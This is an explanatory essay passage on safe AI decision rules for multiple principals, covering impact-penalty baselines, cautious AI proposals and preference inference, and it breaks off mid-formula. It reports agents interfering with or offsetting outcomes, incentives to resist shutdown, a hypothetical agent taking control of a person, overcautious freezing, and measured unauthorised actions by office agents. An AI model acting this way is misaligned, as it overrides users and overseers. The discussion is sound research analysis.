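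There is a good reason to keep at least Dave's veto. Arbital discusses a form of bargaining in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if everyone else would create a heaven, an ordinary person's expected value from failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would therefore do better to let the 1% have everything, as long as they left her alone. Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it is decisive. A veto over being made worse off than in a world without AI removes the threat of being put in such a hell.

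The simplest solution is to use the rule only for small groups and modest tasks. If two people each independently clear 99% of actions, about 98% pass. Bob has no reason to object to an assistant that fixes draughts, because it doesn't determine the world's future. Arbital similarly recommends building the first advanced AI to carry out limited tasks rather than attempting coherent extrapolated volition with it.

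But giving fewer people a veto is dangerous if the agent remains powerful. Cederborg imagines an AI that needs the agreement of only two people. One is a fanatic who thinks half of humanity are heretics, and the other is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. The changes that both accept would make life much better for everyone else and much worse for the heretics, who have no say. The altruist could accept more suffering if the average life would have been worse without the AI.

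The group can therefore be small only if the effects of the agent's actions mostly stay within it. A garden that suits Ana and Ben may still leave a neighbour without a parking space if Ben starts parking in the street. One such garden hardly matters, but if a thousand assistants in the same town each consult only their own households, they could fill the streets with cars while all following the rule.

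## What an action is compared with

The robust rule can't be applied until somebody fixes a baseline. In the shared house, the baseline has so far been leaving things alone. Suppose instead that Ana used to choose the jobs, and that the baseline is what she would have done this year if the assistant hadn't taken over, which is change the heating. Compared with that baseline, Ana loses 4 or 6 units if the assistant chooses the garden, 8 or 9 if it chooses the repair, and 10 if it leaves things alone. The rule now forbids all three, so the assistant has to change the heating, and Ben ends up colder even though nobody's preferences have changed.

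AI researchers have mainly considered four baselines:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began work
- the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted
- the world as it would become if the agent did nothing from this moment on
- the world as it would be if a person were acting in the agent's place

If the world never changes by itself, the first three are the same when the agent makes its first decision. They differ once other people act or the agent has done something.

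### The starting state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the first three baselines in a series of gridworlds. Their penalty, relative reachability, counts every state of the world that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0.99ⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

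max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a room contains two vases and distances don't matter. At the start, the agent can bring about four combinations of whole and broken vases. If it breaks one vase, two combinations remain and the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, one remains and the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the second.

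The starting state works well as a baseline when only the agent changes the environment. If a vase stands on a robot's shortest route across a room, breaking the vase cuts off states that the robot could reach at the start, so the robot goes around it.

This baseline misleads the agent when other people are active. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. Taking the dish off the belt doesn't change the number of steps the agent needs to reach its goal. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish, because eating sushi is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure the agent couldn't observe, so the failure wasn't due only to a bad choice of weight.

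The robust rule has a similar problem with this baseline. If a storm blows down the fence and leaves Ben three units worse off, repairing the draught still leaves Ben 1 two units below where he started. The rule therefore forbids both the repair and doing nothing.

### The world without the agent

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted solves both problems. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, and the storm would still have blown down the fence.

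This baseline gives the wrong result when the belt carries a vase instead of sushi. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. In the experiments, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already warned that when inaction leads to a bad outcome, an agent might restore that outcome after achieving its goal.

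A version of relative reachability that ignored distances avoided the problem. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt makes no state unreachable, and the agent has no penalty to undo.

An agent following the robust rule would have no incentive to put the vase back, because the rule doesn't reward staying close to the baseline. But the rule would allow the agent to put it back, since the vase's owner would be no worse off than if the agent had never existed.

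### Inaction from now on

Attainable utility preservation already compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted the same baseline for relative reachability. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as new damage. With this baseline, the agent left both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

The fix has several drawbacks. An agent that puts a vase on the belt does no visible damage at first, and by the time the vase breaks, a broken vase is part of the baseline. To count the delayed damage, the agent has to simulate what happens if it takes the action and if it doesn't, assuming in both cases that it does nothing afterwards. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent reasoning this way can't jump and plan its landing, because in the simulation it stops acting in mid-air.

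Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and calculated reachability between every pair of states, which means a million pairs for only 1,000 states. They acknowledge that the do-nothing baseline fails whenever doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

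Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended returning to the older baseline, the world in which the agent never acted. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. If the baseline is inaction from now on, the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the agent has no reason to close it, because the vase will break by default. The older baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have stayed whole if the agent had never acted.

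Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because opening the door was only a means to an end, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task. The 2020 paper suggests that designers could prevent undesirable offsetting by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact, not just for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest mapping causes and effects so that the agent can undo its other effects but not the consequences of reaching its goal. They admit that this works only for tasks with a definite goal, and conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

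The 2020 method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but counts only tasks it could also have completed if it had done nothing. The agent took the sushi in every episode without that condition and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards instead, the agent took the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the condition and 0.05 times with it. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in a world without chance events, the condition removes any incentive to interfere.

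The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, an agent that compared only averages could keep the visitor out, break the vase itself 10% of the time, and match the baseline exactly. The robust rule has the same weakness because it uses expected utilities. The 2020 paper favors comparing what the agent did with what would have happened on that particular day, but notes that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

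### A person in the agent's place

An agent that takes over a moving car should do at least as well as the driver it replaces would have done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a baseline of this kind that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. The agent can hand control to the human at any step, and its performance is compared with that of an agent that always does so. Handing over control then replaces doing nothing as the option that is always admissible.

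This baseline misleads if the agent has only a rough prediction of what the person would do. Developers often train a language model by rewarding it for good answers while penalising it for straying from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that such a penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. A predictor that is uncertain about her must give some probability to things she would never do. If it gives a bizarre action a chance of one in a thousand, an agent that is certain to take that action incurs a penalty of only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If it correctly gave the action a probability of zero, the penalty would be infinite. The paper's alternative is "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which counts doubt about whether she would take an action against that action. The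 robust rule does the same with doubt about preferences.

With several principals, somebody also has to decide whose choice of jobs the agent is replacing. If it is Ana's, only the heating passes. If it is Ben's, he would have picked the garden or the repair, depending on which model of him is right, and the heating fails.

### Spending earlier gains

The choice between a fixed baseline and one that moves with events also determines whether the assistant can use up benefits it has already provided. Suppose it can now do one job each year and the gains add up. The table shows the totals compared with a house where it had never done anything.

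| Jobs done so far | Ana 1 | Ana 2 | Ben 1 | Ben 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Repair and garden | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Repair, garden and heating | 18 | 15 | 4 | 0 |

No total is negative, so the assistant can do all three jobs with this fixed baseline. Ben 2 gains three units from the repair, then loses one from the garden and two from the heating. This leaves him as well off as he would have been without an assistant, while Ana has gained at least 15.

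If the baseline is instead the house as it stands each year, the garden fails after the repair, as it did before, because Ben 2 would lose 1. The heating fails too. No permitted job lowers anyone's expected utility under any model, so everyone keeps what they have gained. Bewley's inertia similarly protects what a person currently holds.

Order matters with the fixed baseline. The assistant can't start with the garden or the heating, since each would put Ben below zero under at least one model. It can't do the heating straight after the repair either, because Ben 1 would then be at −1. Of the six possible orders, only repair, garden, heating passes at every step.

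An updated baseline prevents this but has a loophole. If the assistant proposes the repair and the garden as a single job, the combined gains are 8, 5, 6 and 2, so the package passes, although the garden alone would fail. Designers would have to stop the assistant from bundling a harmful job with an unrelated beneficial one. That won't always be easy, because some packages belong together, such as a job that causes a loss and a payment that makes up for it.

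An updated baseline also includes the agent's mistakes. If the assistant botches the repair and leaves the house colder, the colder house becomes the new standard, and the assistant has no reason to fix it, as with the open door. An agent could apply both tests, never leaving anyone worse off than they would have been without it and never taking a step that sets anyone back. This seems to protect Ben best, but the agent would be able to do even less.

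Anyone who can choose the baseline after seeing the results can get almost any answer they like. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an agent's side effects according to their risk. It makes the default action part of a contract so that the operator can't pick a more favorable one after seeing the charge.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines harm only relative to a named alternative. Its harm rate is the share of people who do worse under one action than they would have under another that is worse on average. A drug that helps nine patients in ten and hurts the tenth has a harm rate of 10% compared with no treatment, but could have a harm rate of zero compared with a more dangerous drug. Newer impact penalties also need a baseline action, even in *Calibrating Conservatism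 for Scalable Oversight*, which lets designers replace attainable utility with any scoring function.

### When doing nothing causes harm

Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a rule that seems to need no baseline. An AI would keep track of every plausible hypothesis about how the world works and reject an action if any of them predicted major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among them and predicts such harm, the AI will reject the action. The robust rule's guarantee rests on the same reasoning. Bengio notes that including a false hypothesis only makes the AI too cautious, whereas leaving out a true one could make it confidently wrong about something disastrous.

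In the more precise version, a hypothesis can block an action only if the probability that both the hypothesis is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. Very unlikely hypotheses can therefore never block an action. If the threshold is 1%, for example, this rules out a hypothesis with a 0.5% chance of being true.

Doing nothing can also cause major harm. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the AI pulls a lever that diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Bengio's rule forbids pulling the lever. If the rule also applies to doing nothing, it forbids that too, and the AI has no permitted option. If the rule doesn't apply to doing nothing, inaction is the baseline after all.

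The robust rule with inaction as its baseline also forbids pulling the lever, because the person on the other track would be worse off. A human baseline can reverse the answer. If a signalman would have pulled the lever, the rule instead forbids leaving it alone, because that kills five people who would otherwise have lived.

Critics of Bengio's rule considered letting the AI compare everyone's total well-being with and without its intervention. In the trolley problem, it could then pull the lever if it was certain of the facts, but a small doubt would stop it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tracks are the other way round, so that pulling the lever would kill five people to save one. Pulling it saves 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 lives on average, but under one plausible hypothesis it causes a net loss of four.

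The published reply accepts that such an AI would freeze in an emergency, and concludes that nobody should put it in charge of one. It could still do valuable work that isn't urgent, including research on safer successors. This is a good answer for an AI that advises a laboratory, but a weaker one if AI systems already run hospitals and power grids, where somebody has to act every minute. The reply also concedes that developers whose AI never does anything useful will be tempted to keep lowering its caution until it does.

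Bengio has since given the idea a narrower role. *Introducing LawZero* describes an AI that has no goals and only estimates probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail by rejecting another agent's actions when they are likely to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case for this kind of predictor. The guardrail's safety still depends on what happens after it rejects an action. A rejected email stays in the drafts folder, but a car leaves the road if the guardrail rejects every steering correction by its autopilot.

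### Measuring catastrophe from a baseline

Marklund and colleagues use a baseline to measure how badly an agent performs. Researchers often compare an agent with the best possible one, but an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. The paper's baseline value, V₀, is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. To tell a broken vase from a catastrophe, the paper adds a second reference point. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a random arrangement of blocks where a Minecraft player had built a city. For a severity η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

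V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8. Of that baseline value, 4.1 comes from the present state, which people have already improved, and 3.7 from improvements they would make without the agent. An agent that froze the world would score 4.1 and so lose 47% of the baseline value. It would do no damage compared with the starting state, yet it would come close to the threshold for η = 0.5.

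This definition is meant for judging a method of designing agents. It can't replace the robust rule, because it considers only one designer's preferences and averages over the designer's uncertainty about them, so an agent could score well above the baseline while ruining somebody else's life. It also makes sense only if the world without the agent is better than an arbitrary one. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases. Lindner and colleagues note that impact penalties depend on a similar assumption, that the world is already arranged to suit people.

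### Status quo bias

Existing arrangements suit some people much better than others. Suppose Ana pays £700 of the £1,000 monthly rent for an equal share of the house, because Ben moved in first and wrote the agreement. Splitting the rent equally would cost Ben £200 a month, so the robust rule forbids it however unfair the agreement is. Ana can't compensate him without giving back everything she would gain. The rule would protect Ana equally if Ben were the one paying £700. In a whole society, the rule gives everyone who benefits from an injustice a veto over ending it. It also doesn't limit how unequal the gains can be, so a series of admissible actions could make Ben much richer and Ana barely better off.

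The choice of baseline can reduce this bias. Suppose a tribunal is about to order an equal split. Compared with the starting state, the order makes Ben worse off, so the assistant may only take actions that make up his loss, such as getting the order overturned. This is the sushi problem again, with the tribunal in place of the diner. If the baseline is instead the world in which the assistant never acted, Ben pays £500 in the baseline too, so the rule forbids the assistant to obstruct the order at Ana's expense. That baseline protects whatever people would have done without the assistant, including their reforms.

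Designers could also choose a baseline because it is fair. Leike and colleagues mention using a past state that people consider desirable, and the assistant could similarly start from an equal rent. But somebody would then have to decide what is fair, which is the sort of judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

A better defence is that a baseline only limits what an agent may do unasked. An assistant can refuse to rewrite the rent agreement on its own initiative without endorsing the agreement, and Ana can still argue with Ben, go to the tribunal or move out. Most people would be alarmed if an assistant noticed an injustice and started moving their money to correct it.

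*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often current agents do things unasked. It gave eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It checked every change an agent made against a list of what the user had authorised, rather than comparing the result with inaction. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agents acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

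Authorisation is easier to check than a prediction of what would have happened without the agent. But it doesn't measure harm, so an unrequested comment on a ticket counts the same whether it is helpful or damaging. Each task also had only one user. If Ana asks the assistant to split the rent equally and Ben tells it not to, Ana's request alone doesn't settle whether the assistant should make the change, even though she asked for it.

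The defence also assumes that people have other ways to change things. Suppose Ana's only practical way of challenging the agreement is through assistants that draft complaints, handle the tribunal's cases and manage the payments. If each of them refuses to leave Ben worse off, she has no practical way to challenge it.

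## How the range of plausible preferences can be narrowed

Whatever its baseline, the robust rule is more useful when its plausible sets are smaller, but less safe if they exclude the correct model. The assistant therefore needs good reasons for ruling out models of Ben, and his behaviour alone doesn't provide them.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The paper models her behaviour as the product of a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward function altogether.

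Suppose Ben always picks a garden over a parking space. At least three models fit.

| Model of Ben | Value of garden | Value of parking | How he chooses | Gain from replacing the parking with a garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | Picks what he values most | 1 |
| Perverse | 0 | 1 | Picks what he values least | −1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks the garden whatever he values | 0 |

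Watching Ben pick the garden another thousand times wouldn't narrow the range of plausible preferences, since all three models predict that choice. The perverse model would still rule out the garden if the parking space is the baseline, and the sensible model would still rule out the parking space if the garden is the baseline.

The same trick works for any behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every number in a person's reward function and assume that her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, the model predicts exactly the same behaviour. So for every model in which an action benefits her, an opposite model fits her behaviour equally well and counts the action as an equal loss. Without assumptions about how people err, no action that matters to the person can pass the robust rule.

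Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so perverse Ben is almost as simple as sensible Ben. Some absurd models are among the simplest of all, such as one in which Ben is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. A realistic model has to be longer, because it must record how strongly each bias affects him, including why an arbitrary number might sway him more over chocolate than over wine. (They argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer happened to be the shortest program.)

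In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The call is consistent with both of these opposite aims. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to know what each step represented.

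People can infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One candidate is that people usually choose what they prefer. Suppose the assistant assumes that Ben picks his preferred option 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, and starts with even odds that he prefers the garden. If he picks the garden ten times out of ten, the odds rise to (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

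This rules out perverse Ben, but it can also rule out Ben's true preferences. If Ben picks the garden ten times only because the assistant always lists it first, the assistant is counting one repeated mistake as ten pieces of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### Discarding mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel rely on a narrower assumption, that a choice is a poor guide if the person misunderstood her options. They would discard a choice only when there is reason to think this happened, and would use her remaining choices to rank the options. Under their unambiguous choice relation, a single contrary choice can block a ranking, so discarding choices can add rankings but never remove them.

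Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices that people make when they misunderstand their situation, and look at what the same people choose when they understand it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left when the traffic is coming from the right. Their choices when they notice the traffic are better evidence of what they want. Evidence of a misunderstanding can be as simple as the person saying that she overlooked something, or failing a test of what she knew. It can also come from neuroscience, as when Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards, so choices that addicts make near reminders of the drug deserve less weight than choices they make elsewhere.

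When the evidence is weaker, they would call a choice provisionally suspect and check whether including it changes the conclusion. An assistant could use this check to decide when to ask. If the garden passes with or without a suspect choice, the assistant doesn't need to ask Ben about it.

Asking people which of their own choices should count doesn't settle the question. Suppose Ben picks one option a day in advance and a different one on the day. If the assistant asks him a day in advance which choice to respect, his answer is one more choice made in advance, and it has no special authority over what he does on the day. Asking him which answer to respect raises the same problem again.

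Discarding mistakes also doesn't help when people understand their options and still choose inconsistently. The students who priced wine after thinking about their social security numbers knew what they were buying. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Neither group seems to have misunderstood anything.

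Even a real misunderstanding can be difficult to establish. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts the method in easy cases. If Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, forgetting that it contains pears, her choice is a mistake. But Sugden objects to an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, once with its final payout stated and once with its rate of return. When someone who didn't understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden sees the payout and the rate as like two languages, and thinks people who can't translate between them aren't necessarily making mistakes in either.

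Sugden is right that a failed test doesn't show how Norma reached her valuation. Still, one description is easier to misread than the other. At 6% a year, $100 grows to about $201 in 12 years, but someone who added $6 a year would expect $172. If Norma says she expected $172, discarding her valuation corrects her arithmetic without overriding her tastes. If nobody asks her, the researchers can only guess whether she made that mistake.

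The guess matters because discarding a choice may rule out a model that the assistant needed to consider to avoid harming someone. If the assistant wrongly dismisses Ben's one choice of the parking space as a slip, it drops Ben 2 from the plausible set and digs up the space. Young children and people with dementia are at particular risk, since almost all their choices may be suspect. For them, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, which assumes that the people really are similar.

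### Asking about side effects

An agent can ask people about their preferences as well as watch what they do. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that knows its task but not which side effects its user would mind. The robot may change the "free" features of its surroundings but not the "locked" ones. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This is a strict form of the robust rule for one user, in which no benefit can make up for a change she might object to.

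In their example, the robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes all go through a closed door, and the faster ones also involve moving a box. Asking about everything in the building would be tedious, so the robot works out which questions could matter:

1. It plans the best route as if every unknown feature were free, and notes which features this route changes. Here it notes the carpet.
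2. It treats some of the noted features as locked, plans again, and notes anything new that the new route changes.
3. It repeats this for every combination of noted features, skipping combinations that an earlier plan already covers, until the list stops growing.

The final list contains the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door never appear on it because the robot wouldn't touch them whatever the user said. The shortcut in the last step saves the robot from making new plans for 11 of the 16 combinations.

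The user may still be willing to answer only a few questions. The robot chooses them by minimax regret. The regret of a set of questions is how much better the robot could have done by asking another set of the same size.

Suppose an approved route is worth 0, a route across the carpet is worth 10, a route through the door is worth 6, and the robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, it can miss at most 6, which happens when the carpet is locked and the door is free. If it asks about the door, it can miss as much as 10, which happens when the door is locked and the carpet is free. To minimize its worst-case loss, it asks about the carpet. It would do so even if the carpet had only a 10% chance of being free and the door a 90% chance, although asking about the door would then gain 5.4 on average and asking about the carpet only 1. The method ignores probabilities, which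 is an advantage only when the robot has no good estimate of them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. The robot always had one safe route and could ask a single query about a fixed number of carpets. Their algorithm always found a query as good as the one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. It also did better than random queries and a quicker method that built its query greedily. Its advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, the methods performed about equally well.

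This robot changes only what the user has approved, so a badly chosen question can't make it unsafe and at worst leaves it with a slower route. This is a major advantage over inferring preferences from behaviour, where a poor inference can remove the user's true preferences from the plausible set.

Sometimes the robot starts without an approved route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh have it ask the user about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists. This version does use probabilities. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet, then go through different doors. The carpet has a 50% chance of being free and each door has a 60% chance. It is better to ask about the carpet first, even though the user is more likely to say yes to a door, because a no to the carpet rules out both routes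 and the robot can stop. Starting with the carpet takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with a door and always asking about the feature most likely to be free on the route most likely to be safe.

Their algorithms score each question by how much a yes would help show that a safe route exists and how much a no would help show that none does. In tests on 200 random layouts for each setting, the algorithms needed roughly two or three questions on average when there were 10 to 14 carpets, close to the lowest number possible.

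Both papers consider only one user. With several users, a side effect is acceptable only if nobody minds it. If each of 20 housemates independently has a 90% chance of not minding, the agent will have to ask an average of about nine people, even if it stops at the first objection.

People also have to answer correctly. Ben may forget about his mother's visits and tell the assistant that he has no use for the parking space. The assistant can ask only about things it has thought of, and it has to actually ask, which the language models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often failed to do. Asking still suits the garden case well, since a single question about whether Ben will buy a car could settle it.

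### Dropping unlikely models

When asking isn't practical, the assistant can drop any model whose probability falls below some threshold. Suppose Ben 1 and Ben 2 start out equally likely, and the assistant then notices signs that Ben won't buy a car, such as his lapsed driving licence. Each sign is independent and four times as likely if he is Ben 1. The table shows when the garden passes.

| Signs | Probability of Ben 2 | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
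|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 20% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 5.9% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 1.5% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 0.4% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

After three signs, the assistant makes the garden if the threshold is 5% but leaves the parking space alone if it is 1%. Facts about Ben don't determine which threshold is right, so someone has to decide how much risk of misreading him is acceptable. The acceptable risk should probably be lower for surgery than for gardening.

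A threshold for individual models also depends on how finely the assistant divides them. Suppose there is an 8% chance that Ben will buy a car. As one model, this survives a 5% threshold and blocks the garden. But if the assistant keeps separate models for a petrol car and an electric car, at 4% each, it drops both and the garden passes. The assistant can avoid this by limiting the *total* probability of the models it drops. With a limit of 5%, it could drop one of the two but not both, and the other would still block the garden. (This total is the chance of a miss that goes into the union bound, so it has to shrink as the number of principals grows.)

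The assistant must also choose which models of Ben's preferences to drop before it looks at the actions. Suppose there are 20 equally likely models and 20 jobs, each of which harms Ben under a different model. If the assistant approves any job with at most a 5% chance of harming him, it approves all 20, and if it does them all, one of them is certain to harm him. If it instead drops one model in advance, it approves only the job that harms him under that model.

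A probability threshold doesn't account for how much is at stake, so an agent that uses one can be less cautious than an agent that averages. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Ben is Ben 1, who would gain 5 units from the garden, and a 1% chance that he is Ben 2, who would lose 1,000. An assistant with a 5% threshold excludes Ben 2 and goes ahead. An assistant that averages expects Ben to lose about 5 units and refuses.

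Keeping unlikely models can be dangerous too, but mainly for an agent that averages over them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can take control of a person's behaviour. It is almost sure what she wants, but it gives a small probability to the hypothesis that, once it has taken control, she will really want whatever it makes her do. It can then choose something extremely easy to achieve. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 under either hypothesis, while taking control is worth 9 under the likely one and 210 under the other, which has a probability of 1%. Taking control is worth about 11 on average, so the agent does it. The robust rule forbids this because she loses 1 under the likely hypothesis, and no gain under an unlikely one can offset that loss. An unlikely model can still block an action under this rule.

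Bernheim and Rangel consider applying a similar threshold to choices instead of models. If someone usually picks x over y and rarely picks y over x, a planner might disregard the exceptions. They see two problems with this. An observer can't count how often each choice occurs, because there are endless ways to vary the circumstances of a choice. The person may also think most clearly in the rare circumstance, for example if she understands her options only when they are presented in one unusual way.

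### When there may be no preference to find

All these methods assume there is a right answer about what Ben wants. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They argue that economists who try to correct people's choices picture an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of human psychology. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences should be consistent.

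They test the idea with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose Joe had unlimited intelligence, attention, information and self-control, but the same feelings. He would know exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this might not show that either was better overall. In that case, he could take whichever was at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning, and removing all his mistakes would not reveal a preference between cake and fruit.

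Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. But in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden maintains that departures from the standard theory of choice are systemic, not isolated errors. If so, the robust rule's guarantee may not hold, because it protects Joe as judged by his true utility function, and he may not have one. The assistant could still keep a separate model for each position of the cake, but no evidence would narrow them down to one.

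Sugden's alternative is to judge arrangements by what they allow people to choose. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) sets out this standard without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent. The later response to critics explains it with a pension. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether she will spend it on cruises, care or stray dogs. In the same way, people can want more opportunities without knowing how they will use them.

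That works when one set of options contains the other. The garden gives Ben somewhere to grow vegetables but takes away somewhere to park, so neither set contains the other. For economies, Sugden uses a broader test based on what groups of people could achieve by trading among themselves. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, compares it to the core, the set of allocations that no group could improve on by trading separately. An assistant that took this approach would help Ana and Ben negotiate over the heating rather than try to predict what Ben would accept.

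*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach has limitations of its own. Sugden concedes one of these limitations, that the broader test as first stated only shows whether an economy passes or fails, and sketches an extension that can compare economies. For example, if two separate economies start trading freely, people's joint opportunities grow even though price changes leave some people with fewer options.

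### Whether an extra option passes the rule

The opportunity criterion would suit a cautious agent well if adding an option could never make anyone worse off. Suppose Ana cooks dinner every evening, which is worth 5 to her, and the assistant is considering adding a takeaway button to the kitchen screen.

| Model of Ana | What she does with the button there | Value to her | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
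| Likes takeaways | Orders one | 7 | 2 |
| Prefers cooking | Cooks as before | 5 | 0 |
| Is easily tempted | Orders one and regrets it | 3 | −2 |
| Is easily overwhelmed | Scrolls through 200 restaurants and skips dinner | 0 | −5 |

If Ana always picks what is best for her, and cares only about what she ends up with, an extra option can't make her worse off. The button would then pass the robust rule whatever her tastes were, so the assistant wouldn't need to learn them. But the button fails the rule if she chooses badly in even one plausible model. The assistant has replaced an assumption about what Ana wants with one about how well she chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that neither can be inferred from her behaviour alone.

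An extra option can also hurt someone who makes no mistake at all. Bernheim gives a formula in which a person's well-being from choosing x is

f(x) − α × (the highest g on the menu − g(x)),

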